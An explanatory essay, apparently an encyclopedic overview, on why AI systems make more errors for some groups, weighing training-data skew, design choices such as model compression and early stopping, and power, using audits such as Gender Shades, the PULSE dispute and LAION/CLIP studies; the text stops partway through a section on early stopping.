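# Systematic errors in AI: skewed training data, design choices or structures of power

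## The question and the terms it needs

Artificial intelligence systems often make more mistakes for some groups of people, or in some places, than for others. Researchers have documented the pattern in software that analyses faces, ranks job applicants and predicts where crime will happen. They disagree about its causes, and the disagreement matters because a remedy for one cause may do nothing about another.

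Much of the modern argument starts from an audit, a test that outsiders run on a system to compare how it behaves across groups. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) examined three commercial products, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, that labelled photographed faces "male" or "female". Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one existing collection of test faces and 86.2% of another, so the researchers built their own from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist classified each person's skin type on the six-step Fitzpatrick scale, and the researchers counted the three lightest steps as "lighter" and the rest as "darker". The table gives the share of each group's faces that each product got wrong.

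| Product | All faces | Lighter men | Lighter women | Darker men | Darker women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 0.0% | 1.7% | 6.0% | 20.8% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 0.8% | 6.0% | 0.7% | 34.5% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 0.3% | 7.1% | 12.0% | 34.7% |

Two of these error rates, 0.8% for lighter-skinned men and 34.7% for darker-skinned women, became famous. Each is the highest rate for its group among the three products, the first from Face++ and the second from IBM, though people often quote them as the results of a single classifier. This mistake changes little, since every product did far worse on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the portraits but accounted for between 61% and 72% of the errors. Overall accuracy of around 90% had hidden this disparity.

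The figures are out of date. Buolamwini and Gebru ran their tests in April and May 2017, and Microsoft and IBM released new versions within six months of the paper, as Gebru recounts in a later book chapter, *Race and Gender*. The audit also tested gender classification, which assigns a label to one face. Face recognition decides whether two pictures show the same person, and it has different error patterns, whose causes have been studied in separate experiments. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023) points out that press coverage mostly ignored the difference.

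The audit could not settle why the products failed on darker women, because none of the companies disclosed its training data. Buolamwini and Gebru did weaken one explanation, poor photographs. The South African portraits were consistent in quality and showed both lighter and darker people, and all three products still did worst on darker women. Skin colour alone is also a doubtful explanation, because Face++ did slightly better on darker men than on lighter men. The researchers offered a reasonable but unconfirmed conjecture that darker skin might go along with face shapes, or with ways of presenting as a man or a woman, that were rarer in the companies' training data.

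### How a model learns, and how it errs

Engineers build a modern image classifier from examples, without writing rules about jaws or hair. They start with a model, which is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, and a collection of examples. Each example has a label, which is the recorded answer the model should predict. Here, an example is a photograph labeled "female". The model predicts a label, a program measures how far the prediction is from the recorded answer, and an automatic procedure adjusts the values slightly so that the next prediction for that photograph would be closer. After many repetitions over many examples, the model can predict labels well for faces it has never processed.

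This procedure favours any regularity that lowers the error, whether or not a person would think it relevant. Suppose that nearly all the women in the examples have long hair. Hair length then predicts the label well, and a model that relies on it will score well in training but later label short-haired women as men. The training distribution is the mix of examples, and of associations among them, that a model learns from. The definition includes associations because a collection can hold equal numbers of men and women and still link women with long hair.

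To find out how often a model errs, a tester needs ground truth, the answers used to judge its outputs right or wrong. People produce these answers, though the term suggests a fact of nature. In *Gender Shades*, the annotators inferred each politician's gender from the name, titles such as Mr or Ms, and the photograph. The companies never explained in their documentation whether "male" and "female" meant gender identity or biological sex.

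Errors are systematic when they recur in the same direction or for the same group. A classifier that mislabels one face in twenty with no pattern makes random errors, but if most of the mislabeled faces belong to short-haired women, its errors are systematic. An error gap is the difference between a model's error rates for two groups or places. IBM's product had an error rate of 34.7% for darker-skinned women and 0.3% for lighter-skinned men, a gap of 34.4 percentage points. A gap that large is strong evidence of systematic error, but it could have several causes.

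### Two meanings of "bias"

Most of this literature uses the word "bias", which has two meanings. In statistics it is a neutral term for a consistent deviation from a true value. The philosopher Stinson (2022), in *Fuck the Algorithm*, gives the example of a survey whose sign-up sheet hangs near the top of a notice board. Tall people sign up more often, so the survey overestimates the average height of the population, but nobody is treated unjustly.

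In its moral sense, bias means unfair treatment. Stinson takes the distinction between statistical and moral bias from Friedman and Nissenbaum's *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), which holds that a system discriminates unfairly when it denies people a good or an opportunity on "grounds that are unreasonable or inappropriate". Both kinds of bias depart from a norm, which is a true value for statistical bias and a standard of fairness for moral bias, and a system can violate either norm without violating the other. In the 2020/21 school year, Toronto-area school boards assigned children to online classes in alphabetical order. Hiring teachers took longer than planned, so children at the end of the alphabet had to wait. Those whose surnames began with Z, the overwhelming majority of them Chinese-Canadian, started two weeks late, although the sorting contained no statistical error. Stinson contrasts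 this with a university exam that also seated students by surname and so put nearly 80 Asian students in one hall. The desks and lighting there were as good as in the other halls, so these students, unlike the Toronto children, were not disadvantaged.

An error gap is a measurement. Whether it is also an injustice depends on what the system does to people and what they were owed.

### The dispute over a blurred photograph

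In June 2020 the question of causes became a public dispute. *PULSE* (Menon, Damian and colleagues, 2020) had presented a tool that turns a blurred picture of a face into a sharp one. Blurring destroys information, so many sharp faces shrink to the same blurred picture, and it is impossible to tell from that picture alone which one was the original. PULSE searches for a plausible candidate using StyleGAN, a generator trained on portraits from the photo site Flickr that produces realistic faces of people who do not exist. It adjusts the generator's input step by step until the resulting face, once shrunk, matches the blurred picture. On 20 June a Twitter user posted the white man's face that PULSE had produced from a pixelated but easily recognisable picture of Barack Obama.

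Yann LeCun, a deep learning pioneer and then Facebook's chief AI scientist, wrote that "ML systems are biased when data is biased." He said the underlying network had learned mainly from pictures of white people, and that the same system trained on a dataset from Senegal would make everyone look African. Timnit Gebru, co-author of *Gender Shades* and then a leader of Google's ethical AI team, replied that she was sick of this framing and wrote, "You can't just reduce harms caused by ML to dataset bias." Synced's *Yann LeCun Quits Twitter Amid Acrimonious Exchanges on AI Bias* (2020) reported the exchange.

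Gebru referred LeCun to a tutorial that she and her colleague Emily Denton had just given at a major computer vision conference. According to AIhub's *Tutorial on fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics in computer vision* (2020), its first part covered who benefits from the technology and who is harmed. In the tutorial, she complained that the field understood the need for more diverse datasets but little beyond that. VentureBeat's *A deep learning pioneer's teachable moment on AI bias*, a column that took her side, reports her saying that fairness is "not just about data sets" or mathematics but also about society. In her chapter, Gebru argues at more length that when only a narrow slice of humanity has the power to build a technology, the harm falls on those who had no part in making it. She adds that some tools do damage however accurate they are, such as gender classifiers,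 which treat gender as fixed and visible and can expose transgender people in public. Better data might have closed every gap in the *Gender Shades* table without addressing this objection.

LeCun then narrowed his claim. He replied that he had been describing this one system, and that he would have written "only" if he had meant that data were the sole cause. The Gradient, an online magazine that collected the exchange, reproduces his list of five causes of societal bias: the data, the features (the properties of the input that a model uses), the model's architecture, its objective and the way people deploy it. He still held that data had become the primary cause, because modern networks learn their features from raw input instead of relying on features that engineers design by hand. Others disputed this. El Mahdi El Mhamdi, another researcher, argued that a system trained on the whole American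 population would make almost everyone look white if it minimised the average error, while minimising the median error might produce more Black faces. He argued this from principle, without an experiment to support it. The quarrel was also about manners and standing, and LeCun left Twitter at the end of the month.

The evidence on PULSE supports LeCun in part. Menon and colleagues changed the region of the generator's inputs that PULSE searches and restarted the search from many random points, but neither seemed to have an effect. They also measured how often PULSE found any matching face, which was 79.2% of the time for Black faces, 83.4% for white faces and 90.2% for Latino faces. This variation does not look like the source of the problem. They concluded that the problem came from the generator, and cited a separate count in which 72.6% of the generator's faces were white. But the generator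 is itself a trained model, and generators of this kind can neglect rarer kinds of examples. Menon and colleagues allowed that this may have worsened any skew in the Flickr portraits.

In *Benchmarking the Fairness of Image Upsampling Methods*, Laszkiewicz, Daunhawer and colleagues (2024) ran something close to LeCun's thought experiment. They trained PULSE and four other methods on about 87,000 faces spread almost evenly over seven racial categories, and separately on a subset of about 20,000 faces, more than 80% of them white. Then they measured how often a separate classifier put the sharpened face in a different racial category from the original. For a method called DDRM, the balanced data cut this error from 68% to 36%. For PULSE, it fell only from 65% to 59%. The balanced data also made PULSE's failures more even across groups, but still less even than those of the other four methods.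 These included DDRM, whose failures had been the most uneven of the five after training on the mostly white set.

A further test used inputs so blurred that they carried no information about race. PULSE returned almost only white faces when trained on the mostly white set. After training on the balanced set, it returned no white faces, and nearly every output counted as Southeast Asian or Latino. LeCun was right that different data would change the faces, but his explanation leaves out how much the method matters. With the same balanced data, DDRM came close to even results on most groups, while PULSE had a new skew. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from balance, because the balanced set was also more than four times larger and Laszkiewicz and colleagues did not separate the two effects.

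### Where a bias sits and who answers for it

More than two decades before PULSE, Friedman and Nissenbaum sorted unfair bias in computer systems by its source. Preexisting bias comes from society or from the system's designers, and usually predates the system. Technical bias comes from the technology itself, for example from a screen too small to show every option or a crude formal definition of an ambiguous concept. Emergent bias appears in use, when users differ from those the designers had in mind, for example when people who cannot read have to follow written instructions.

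The categories are useful, but real cases tend to fit more than one. Stinson discusses Street Bump, a smartphone app that registered bumps during car rides so that a city could decide which roads to repair. Smartphones were more common in wealthy neighbourhoods, so the reports came from there. One could call this preexisting bias, because wealth was already unequal, technical bias, because the app needed a certain kind of phone, or emergent bias, because the designers had misjudged who would use it.

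Stinson's remedy is to ask separately where in the system the bias is located and who, if anyone, is responsible for it. The bias may be in the choice of problem, the collection of data, the design of the algorithm, the building of the model or its use. Responsibility ranges from deliberate discrimination through recklessness and negligence to honest accident. Answering one question does not answer the other. Careful people may produce a skewed dataset because they had nothing better available, and well-meaning programmers can build a biased model.

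This distinction makes much of the 2020 quarrel easier to follow. LeCun's opening remark was about location, while Gebru's replies were largely about responsibility and who gets to decide what the field builds. When LeCun turned to responsibility, he assigned the duty of care more to the engineers who deploy products than to researchers. This drew more objections from researchers who thought their own work sets the norms engineers follow.

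Disputes like this one have produced three broad positions on what causes error gaps. The data view holds that the gaps mainly reflect the training distribution. The design view holds that choices about objectives, models and later training create additional gaps. The power view traces the gaps to unequal power over what people record, build, test and use.

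## The view that models err because their training data are skewed

The data view starts from the fact that training reduces a model's total error, and the most common kinds of example contribute most to that total. A model can therefore reach a low total error by following a pattern that holds for most examples but gives wrong answers for a small group.

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. In a dataset of 1,000 cases, 900 come from group A and 100 from group B. A model must predict an outcome of 0 or 1 using only a feature x, without information about group membership. The feature is also 0 or 1, and each value is equally common within each group. For either value of x, the outcome equals x in 90% of group A cases and is the opposite of x in 90% of group B cases.

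| | Cases | Outcome equals x | Outcome is the opposite of x | Error rate of a model that follows x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 900 | 810 | 90 | 10% |
| Group B | 100 | 10 | 90 | 90% |
| Both | 1,000 | 820 | 180 | 18% |

Following x is the best rule available, since predicting the opposite of x would be wrong 820 times out of 1,000 and ignoring x would be wrong half the time. Training therefore produces a model that follows x, and it errs on 10% of group A, 90% of group B and 18% of all cases. The two groups' error rates differ by 80 percentage points even though every label is correct and the model has the lowest overall error available.

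### Gender associations in web images

Real training sets hold millions or billions of examples, and companies rarely disclose theirs. The most informative studies therefore use models whose data are public. LAION-400M contains about 400 million images from the web, each paired with its alt-text, the short description in the web page's code. Developers have used it to train versions of CLIP, a model that learns to match images with text. CLIP turns each image or piece of text into a list of numbers. Training makes these lists more similar for matching pairs and less similar for mismatched ones, so the similarity between a picture's list and a word's list shows how strongly the model associates the two.

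*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) measured associations in the data and in the models and compared the two. LAION-400M does not record who appears in its pictures, so the researchers used an object-detection program, which drew about 277 million boxes around people. They discarded every box with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because automatic gender labels became unreliable below that size, and kept 199.9 million boxes in 107.5 million images.

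To label the boxes, they had three language models that can process images each mark a sample of 3 million boxes as female, male, mixed or unclear. The researchers then trained a classifier on 100,000 boxes, nearly all of which the three models had agreed on, and used it to label the whole collection. They built another classifier in much the same way for seven categories of perceived race or ethnicity.

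The gender classifier reproduced 97.2% of the labels set aside for testing, but this overstates its accuracy because the test labels came from the same three models. On two existing annotated datasets it scored 95% and 90%. Two people also labelled 648 images by hand. They and the classifier never confused men with women, although they sometimes disagreed about whether a box was unclear or mixed. Race was harder to classify. Agreement was measured with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 at chance level and 1 when agreement is perfect. The classifier scored 0.64 against the human annotators, who scored only 0.65 against each other. The subjectivity of the categories seems to limit agreement more than the quality of the classifier does.

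The labels showed that the collection was skewed. About 42% of the boxes showed men and 35% showed women. The group that the classifier labelled white was roughly four times the size of the next largest, although more than half of the boxes gave no clear sign of race. When a caption contained one of 63 crime-related words, men appeared 57% more often than their overall share would predict, people perceived as Black 51% more often, and people perceived as Middle Eastern 206% more often. People perceived as white appeared 22% less often.

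For the comparison with models, Girrbach and colleagues took words for social categories, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", and kept those that appeared at least 100 times in the captions. This left 2,261 words from one published list and 356 from another. For each word they gathered the images whose captions contained it, kept those showing only women or only men, and calculated the share showing women. If 1,000 such images went with "sailor" and 200 of them showed women, the word's share would be 0.2. They then measured how far each CLIP model leaned towards one gender for a word c:

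d(c) = (average similarity of c to images of women − average similarity of c to images of men) ÷ standard deviation of c's similarity to all these images

A positive value means the model places the word closer to women. Each word had a score for the data and a score for the model, and the researchers fitted a straight line through these points. R² is the fraction of the variation in the model's scores that the line accounts for. For one CLIP model, R² was between 0.57 and 0.71, depending on which photographs of men and women the researchers used, and the pattern held across 12 CLIP models.

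They repeated the exercise with two versions of Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text. For each word, they generated images until 100 clearly showed one man or one woman, or until they had made 500 attempts, and then calculated the share of women. R² was 0.64 for one version and 0.63 for the other. The researchers used LAION-400M as a proxy for Stable Diffusion's actual training data, which came from parts of a larger LAION collection that they expected to have a similar mix.

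Girrbach and colleagues summarise these results by writing that the data predict 60–70% of the gender bias in CLIP and Stable Diffusion. This figure measures how well the data predict which words lean more towards men or women than other words do, not how much of the bias balanced data would remove. A model that doubled every skew in its data would fit a straight line perfectly, so a model can exaggerate the skews and still have a high R². The equivalent test for race was inconclusive because too few of the words appeared often enough with people who were not white.

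The pattern extends beyond LAION-400M. *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues, 2025) studied 131 CLIP models trained on 26 datasets and found that a model's training dataset predicted its social associations.

### Political stances in language models

Gender is comparatively simple to test because a word and a picture of a woman either occur together or do not, whereas a political position is spread over whole arguments. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) examines whether language models also take on political positions from their data. It studies three families of open models, OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, chosen because their training data do not overlap.

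The researchers drew large random samples of English documents from the training sets, between about 145,000 and 474,000 from each, and used two language models to sort them into left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral. Nearly all were neutral. About 5% of documents had a political leaning in the data for pretraining, the long first training pass over a large body of text. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset, by a factor of 1.66 to 2.55 in the pretraining sets. The two highest ratios, up to 6.29, came from the much smaller sets for post-training, the later training meant to make a model helpful. In a test on news articles, the sorting method missed left-leaning documents more often than right-leaning ones, so the true imbalance may be larger.

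Ceron and colleagues measured stances on eight policy issues, including migration, social welfare, law and order and environmental protection, because a ratio of documents does not show what the documents argue for. They calculated a dataset's stance on an issue as (S − O) / (S + O), where S is the number of documents that support the policy and O the number that oppose it. With 300 supporting and 100 opposing documents, the stance would be 0.5. To score the models comparably, they used 239 statements from online tools that help European voters choose a party, such as a proposal for free childcare for all parents on at least three days a week. They gave the models each statement in six wordings with 12 different instructions and collected 30 answers for each combination, or 2,160 answers per statement. Scores could range from −1 for a model that always disagreed with a policy to 1 for a model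 that always agreed.

Across the eight issues, the stance of the model correlated closely with the stance of the data, with an average of r = 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relation. The correlation was already 0.92 for the base version of OLMo 3, which had been pretrained but not post-trained, and 0.88 for Falcon 2. OLMo 3 reached 0.96 after the first stage of post-training. Pythia was the exception, with a correlation of 0.66 that was not statistically significant, and it gave many invalid answers. The most useful result for the data view is that the correlation appeared before post-training. If the political lean of chatbots came only from companies' later efforts to make them polite and acceptable, base models should not have it.

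The average is less reliable than it looks because five of its seven pairings of a model with a dataset involve OLMo 3. Taking one base model from each family gives an average of about 0.82. The study also covers only eight issues, and the 95% confidence interval for Falcon 2 runs from 0.46 to 0.98. The stances of the four pretraining datasets correlate with one another at 0.96 on average, so Falcon 2 would probably match Pythia's data about as well as its own. The study shows that models resemble typical English web text, but it cannot show that a dataset with different politics would have produced a model with different politics. Ceron and colleagues call the link associative rather than causal.

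Neither this study nor the one on LAION-400M measured error rates. There is no ground truth for how strongly a model should associate "sailor" with men, or for what stance it should take on migration. The two studies show that associations pass from data into models, and the two-group example shows how an association can lead to different error rates between groups. The best evidence about errors themselves comes from face analysis, where developers have changed their products and auditors have measured the results.

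### Repairs to commercial products

*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the *Gender Shades* tests in August 2018, fifteen months after the originals, using the same portraits of members of parliament on new versions released by Microsoft, IBM and Face++. Error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. The gap in error rates between the best and worst groups shrank from 20.8 to 1.5 points at Microsoft, from about 34 to 3.6 at Face++ and from 34.4 to 16.7 at IBM. Error rates for lighter-skinned men, which were already almost zero, changed little. Overall error rates also fell, by 5.7 to 8.3 points, so the companies narrowed the gaps without worsening performance for everyone else.

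Such quick repairs are strong evidence against the idea that darker faces are inherently hard for software to classify, or that cameras capture them too poorly, because most of the errors went away even though the portraits were the same. The companies also credited data. IBM wrote that "AI systems are only as effective as the data they're trained on", and Microsoft made a similar statement.

The episode is a seriously incomplete test of the data view, though, because none of the companies published what it had changed. They may have introduced new training pictures together with a new model or training method, and an outsider cannot separate the effects. The products may also have improved more on this test than elsewhere, because the original paper described its portraits well enough for a company to rebuild the collection, even though the portraits were not public. IBM built a replica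 and reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, but it counted only predictions made with more than 99% confidence. Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97%.

The auditors also tested products from two companies that *Gender Shades* had not named. Amazon's product misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women, and the one from Kairos, a smaller American firm, misclassified 22.5%. Public criticism may explain why the three named companies did better. But Amazon's and Kairos's products had not been tested on these portraits in 2017, so nobody knows how much they had improved since then.

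### Where a face recognition algorithm comes from

If error gaps reflect the training distribution, algorithms from different parts of the world should have different gaps, because their developers tend to train them on different faces. LeCun made a prediction of this kind in his remark about a dataset from Senegal. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published the largest body of evidence on this question. Its *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) tested 189 mostly commercial algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people, taken from police, visa, immigration and border records.

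Face recognition, unlike gender classification, can fail in two ways. It can fail to match two pictures of the same person (a false negative) or match pictures of two different people (a false positive). False negative rates often differed between groups by a factor of less than 3, while false positive rates often differed by a factor of 10 to more than 100. In good-quality photographs from applications for immigration benefits, false positives were most common for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia and least common for people from Eastern Europe.

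Several algorithms developed in China did not fit this pattern. They had low false positive rates on East Asian faces, sometimes lower than on white faces. This reversal is hard to explain by the faces themselves, because if East Asian faces were harder to tell apart, they should be harder for Chinese software too. Grother and colleagues treat the developer's location as a proxy for the racial mix of the training data, and note that researchers had observed the same effect in 2011.

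A developer's country is still only a proxy for its training data. NIST tested finished algorithms and did not analyse causes. Chinese developers may differ from American or European ones in the faces they test on and the customers they serve, as well as in their training pictures. The same report gives less support to the data explanation for other gaps. False positives were two to five times as common for women as for men, a difference found in most of the algorithms and datasets. A shortage of female faces might account for this, but NIST's tests give no evidence either way. Experiments that train face recognition on balanced data can check such claims directly.

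### What a correlation can establish

The evidence so far is mostly correlational, which is weaker than evidence from an intervention, in which someone changes the data, holds everything else fixed and trains again. This limitation is less serious for gender associations, because a CLIP model trained from scratch starts with random values and can learn that sailors are usually men only from its training data. The direction of the association therefore almost has to come from the data, but its strength is less certain because the training procedure could raise or lower it.

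*FairDeDup* (2024) compares CLIP-style models trained on the full LAION-400M with models trained on versions from which a program had removed near-duplicate images. Removing duplicates with an existing method, SemDeDup, made some biases stronger and others weaker on standard fairness tests. A modified method, designed with fairness in mind, did better than SemDeDup in nearly all the cases studied and kept the models about as useful. This is direct evidence that the choice of images affects bias. It also shows that removing data can change biases unintentionally, since SemDeDup was meant only to remove repetition.

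The 30–40% of variation that the straight line leaves unexplained is harder to interpret, but Girrbach and colleagues suggest several sources. Associations can be indirect. If "captain" rarely appeared with pictures of people but often with the word "sailor", a model might link "captain" to men through "sailor". This would still be an effect of the data, but counting which words appear with which pictures would miss it. The training procedure could also strengthen or weaken associations in the data, which would be an effect of the model. The researchers note that measuring this effect would require training CLIP models from scratch with different procedures. Fitting a curve instead of a straight line raises R² by only one to three percentage points, so a simple curved relation explains little of the remaining variation.

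Part of the unexplained variation probably has nothing to do with either the data or the model, so it should not all be attributed to design choices. When the researchers kept the same CLIP model and training data and changed only the photographs that represented men and women, R² ranged from 0.57 to 0.71. It was highest with pictures from LAION-400M itself. Labelling mistakes, and words that appear only a little more than 100 times, would also add noise and lower R².

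### More data or different data

The data view naturally suggests that developers should collect more data. Much of the evidence against this comes from comparisons of LAION-400M with a larger successor, LAION-2B, which has about two billion image–text pairs. In *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024) tested CLIP models that the open-source project OpenCLIP had trained on one collection or the other. They used 597 portraits of people wearing the same grey T-shirt and a neutral expression. For each portrait, the model chose one of eight labels: "human being", "animal", three kinds of ape, "thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person".

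At the largest model size, the version trained on more data chose "criminal" far more often. The share given that label rose from 12% to 77% for Black men, from 2% to 71% for Latino men, from 8% to 61% for white men and from 0% to 29% for Asian men. In two smaller models the share mostly fell. One of them labelled 99% of Black men "criminal" when trained on LAION-400M and 80% when trained on LAION-2B.

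In the largest model, the rise in "criminal" for Black men came with a fall of about 65 percentage points in "suspicious person", while "human being" hardly changed, so the model had replaced one insulting label with another. With the larger dataset, the share of people it called "human being" fell most for white women, by 56 points, and Latina women, by 41, while it rose by 50 for Asian men. The larger dataset did make this model worse for several groups, but the best-known figures do not measure how much. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that different labels or wording could easily flip the results. They also could not control other settings that differed between the models, such as the length of training.

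A different test found that the amount of training data had almost no effect. *Balancing the Picture* (2023) reports how unevenly men and women appear among the images a model retrieves for a caption after its gendered words are removed. On one version of this measure, the OpenCLIP model trained on 400 million image-text pairs scored 0.26 and the one trained on two billion scored 0.27.

Birhane and Prabhu (2023), in *Into the LAION's Den*, found that hateful content, by their measure, increased by nearly 12% from LAION-400M to the larger LAION-2B. Defenders of the data view have a good reply to this evidence that more data can hurt, which is that the filter had also changed. LAION's curators used an existing CLIP model to score how well each caption fitted its image and discarded pairs below a threshold, which was 0.30 for the first collection and 0.28 for the second. Even without such changes,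 a larger sample from the same source need not dilute a skew. In the two-group example, ten times as many cases in the same proportions would leave every error rate unchanged. More data may even let a model reproduce society's associations in finer detail. Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI*, studied judgements of character from faces and found that the larger a CLIP model's dataset was, the more the structure of its biases resembled that of human biases.

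According to this reply, the composition of the training data matters more than its size. Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025) tested this in *Data Matters Most* by comparing OpenCLIP models with OpenAI's original CLIP models, which learned from 400 million unreleased image-text pairs. All the models shared the same training objective, and some pairs of models also matched in size and amount of data. The table gives the results for the label "criminal" on a balanced set of about 10,000 faces. Skew is the relative difference between the rates at which a model applies the label to two groups. If a model labels 12% of one group and 8% of another as criminals, the skew is 0.5, and equal rates give a skew of 0. The figure for race is an average over pairs of groups.

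| Training data | Model size | Gender skew | Race skew |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 400 million pairs | Smaller | 1.19 | 1.81 |
| OpenAI, 400 million pairs | Larger | 0.23 | 5.28 |
| LAION-400M | Smaller | 0.45 | 1.64 |
| LAION-400M | Larger | 2.18 | 2.76 |
| LAION-2B | Smaller | 1.07 | 1.30 |
| LAION-2B | Larger | 2.65 | 4.02 |

Replacing OpenAI's data with LAION-400M changed the skew more than moving from LAION-400M to LAION-2B did in three of the four comparisons that the table allows, and in six of eight when a further set of test pictures is included. This supports the claim that the source of the data matters more than the quantity. However, with the data held fixed, the larger model often had a very different skew from the smaller one. These changes were on average at least as big as those from a change of source, so the results do not show that data are the dominant cause overall.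 Enlarging the model reduced gender skew with OpenAI's data and increased it with LAION's.

Al Sahili and colleagues explain that reversal in favour of the data view. Since the objective was the same, they argue, the difference must come from what the extra capacity learns from each dataset. That is plausible, but it implies that data and model size act together. They summarise the change to LAION data as better for gender and worse for race, but their table shows the opposite for the larger model. Their measure is also relative, so it swings widely when a label is rare, and the larger LAION-400M model labelled only 3% of these faces criminal, compared with 13% for the larger OpenAI model. Because OpenAI's data are secret, nobody outside the company can identify which difference in composition was responsible.

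The composition of a training dataset depends partly on earlier models and on engineers' decisions about what to keep. LAION's curators, for example, selected data using a trained model and a threshold they set by hand. Ghate and colleagues found that datasets filtered with sophisticated techniques to improve a model's performance tended to be associated with more bias.

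## The view that design choices add errors of their own

After collecting the data, engineers still choose the model's size and structure, the quantity that training minimises, the length of training and any changes before release. They also choose which label the model should predict and how to split text into pieces, and the way text is split can favour some languages over others. On the design view, any of these choices can widen error gaps even if the data stay the same.

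The best-known statement of this view is *Moving Beyond “Algorithmic Bias is a Data Problem”* (2021) by the computer scientist Sara Hooker, which attacks the belief that a model merely reflects the bias in its dataset. Hooker accepts that skewed data do harm, but argues that repairing them is costly and demanding. Developers must know in advance which features cause the bias, and they need complete labels for protected attributes, such as race, and for every proxy. The work on LAION-400M shows how hard such labels are to obtain, since even human annotators agreed only moderately about perceived race.

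If data will always be uneven, it matters how a design treats rare examples. Two models with almost the same average accuracy can make their mistakes on different people. Stinson quotes Hooker's remark that modelling choices "express a preference for final model behavior". The best-tested of these choices are compression, short training and privacy protection.

### Compression

Engineers compress a model so that it runs on a phone or a cheaper computer. One method, pruning, sets many of the model's weights (its adjustable values) to zero, usually starting with the smallest. Another, quantization, stores each weight with less precision. Both can leave overall accuracy nearly unchanged.

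Pruning probably harms recognition of rare examples most because they shape few of the model's weights. A common kind of example shapes many weights over thousands of repetitions, so the model can lose some of them and still recognise it. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) describes each category in a dataset as a mixture of subgroups, many of them rare, and argues that a model may need to memorise single examples to handle the rare ones well. Pruning removes the spare capacity that this memorising uses. Overall accuracy barely falls, because rare examples make up little of the test.

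In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) tested compressed networks on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They trained 30 models at each level of pruning to separate its effect from chance. Removing 90% of the weights lowered accuracy from 76.7% to 72.6%, but the change in 637 categories differed significantly from the average change. Quantization to 8 bits affected fewer categories in this way, 119 in all. The categories that lost accuracy lost far more than the others gained.

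Some of these losses may not be real errors. When 85 people inspected a sample of images, they found wrong or inadequate labels on 20% of the images whose predicted category changed with pruning and on 9% of the rest. Many of the affected images also showed several objects, so more than one answer was reasonable.

In a second study, *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) compared groups of people. They trained models to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities. Blond women made up 14% of the training pictures and blond men 0.85%. Removing 95% of the weights lowered accuracy from 94.7% to 93.4%. The table gives the error rates before pruning and the rates after it, calculated from the relative changes in the study.

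| Type of error | Men, before | Men, after | Women, before | Women, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other hair labelled blond (false positive) | 0.9% | 1.4% | 4.1% | 4.4% |
| Blond hair missed (false negative) | 62.7% | 67.9% | 19.1% | 26.8% |
| All errors | 2.4% | 3.0% | 7.2% | 8.9% |

Hooker and colleagues emphasise that false positives rose by 49.5% for men and 6.3% for women, and they link the difference to the shortage of blond men. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because false positives for men are mistakes about men who are not blond, and such men are common in the data. Mistakes about blond men are false negatives, which rose by about 5 percentage points, less than the 8 points for blond women. The model already missed most blond men before compression. The results for age are more convincing, since total errors rose by 49% for men not labelled young and by 8% for young men.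 Rare attributes were also overrepresented among the images on which compressed and uncompressed models disagreed.

Compression does not always have this effect. *Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (2023) reports that models can lose up to 90% of their weights without added bias if engineers prune across the whole network and then train it further. This supports the design view, because engineers can then avoid the harm without collecting new data.

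These experiments used small image classifiers. For language models, *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026) compared ten models with 50 quantized versions of them on 13 tests of social bias. Up to 21% of answers switched between biased and unbiased, even where the overall bias score did not change significantly. Answers switched far more often when the original model was uncertain than when it was confident, and 4-bit versions changed four to six times as much as 8-bit versions. Bias increased by up to 18.6% for some groups and decreased by up to 14.1% for others.

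Overall, the models were as likely to become less biased as more biased, and the groups that fared worse varied unpredictably between model families. These tests therefore do not support the simple account that compression always harms rare groups most. *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), however, reports more stereotyping and unfairness but less toxic language. Hua and colleagues attribute such conflicts between studies to differences in test sets and scoring methods. A company that compresses a model would have to test its own version group by group.

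### Stopping training early

Engineers often stop training when overall accuracy stops rising, but the model may not yet have learned its rarer examples. Each training step changes the weights in the direction that lowers the total error fastest. If 97% of the examples belong to a majority, they largely determine that direction until the model predicts them well. The other 3% have little influence until then. By that time overall accuracy looks excellent, since a model that is right about the whole majority and wrong about the whole minority scores 97%.

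Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025) analyse this mathematically in *When majority rules, minority loses*. They split the total error into a majority part and a minority part. Under certain conditions, every solution that training on all the data could reach has weights within a distance of 4τ/δ from those of a solution that ignores the minority. τ limits the size of the minority error's gradient and how quickly that gradient can change, while δ measures how sharply the majority's error curves near its own solutions. A smaller minority makes τ smaller, which brings the two solutions closer together.

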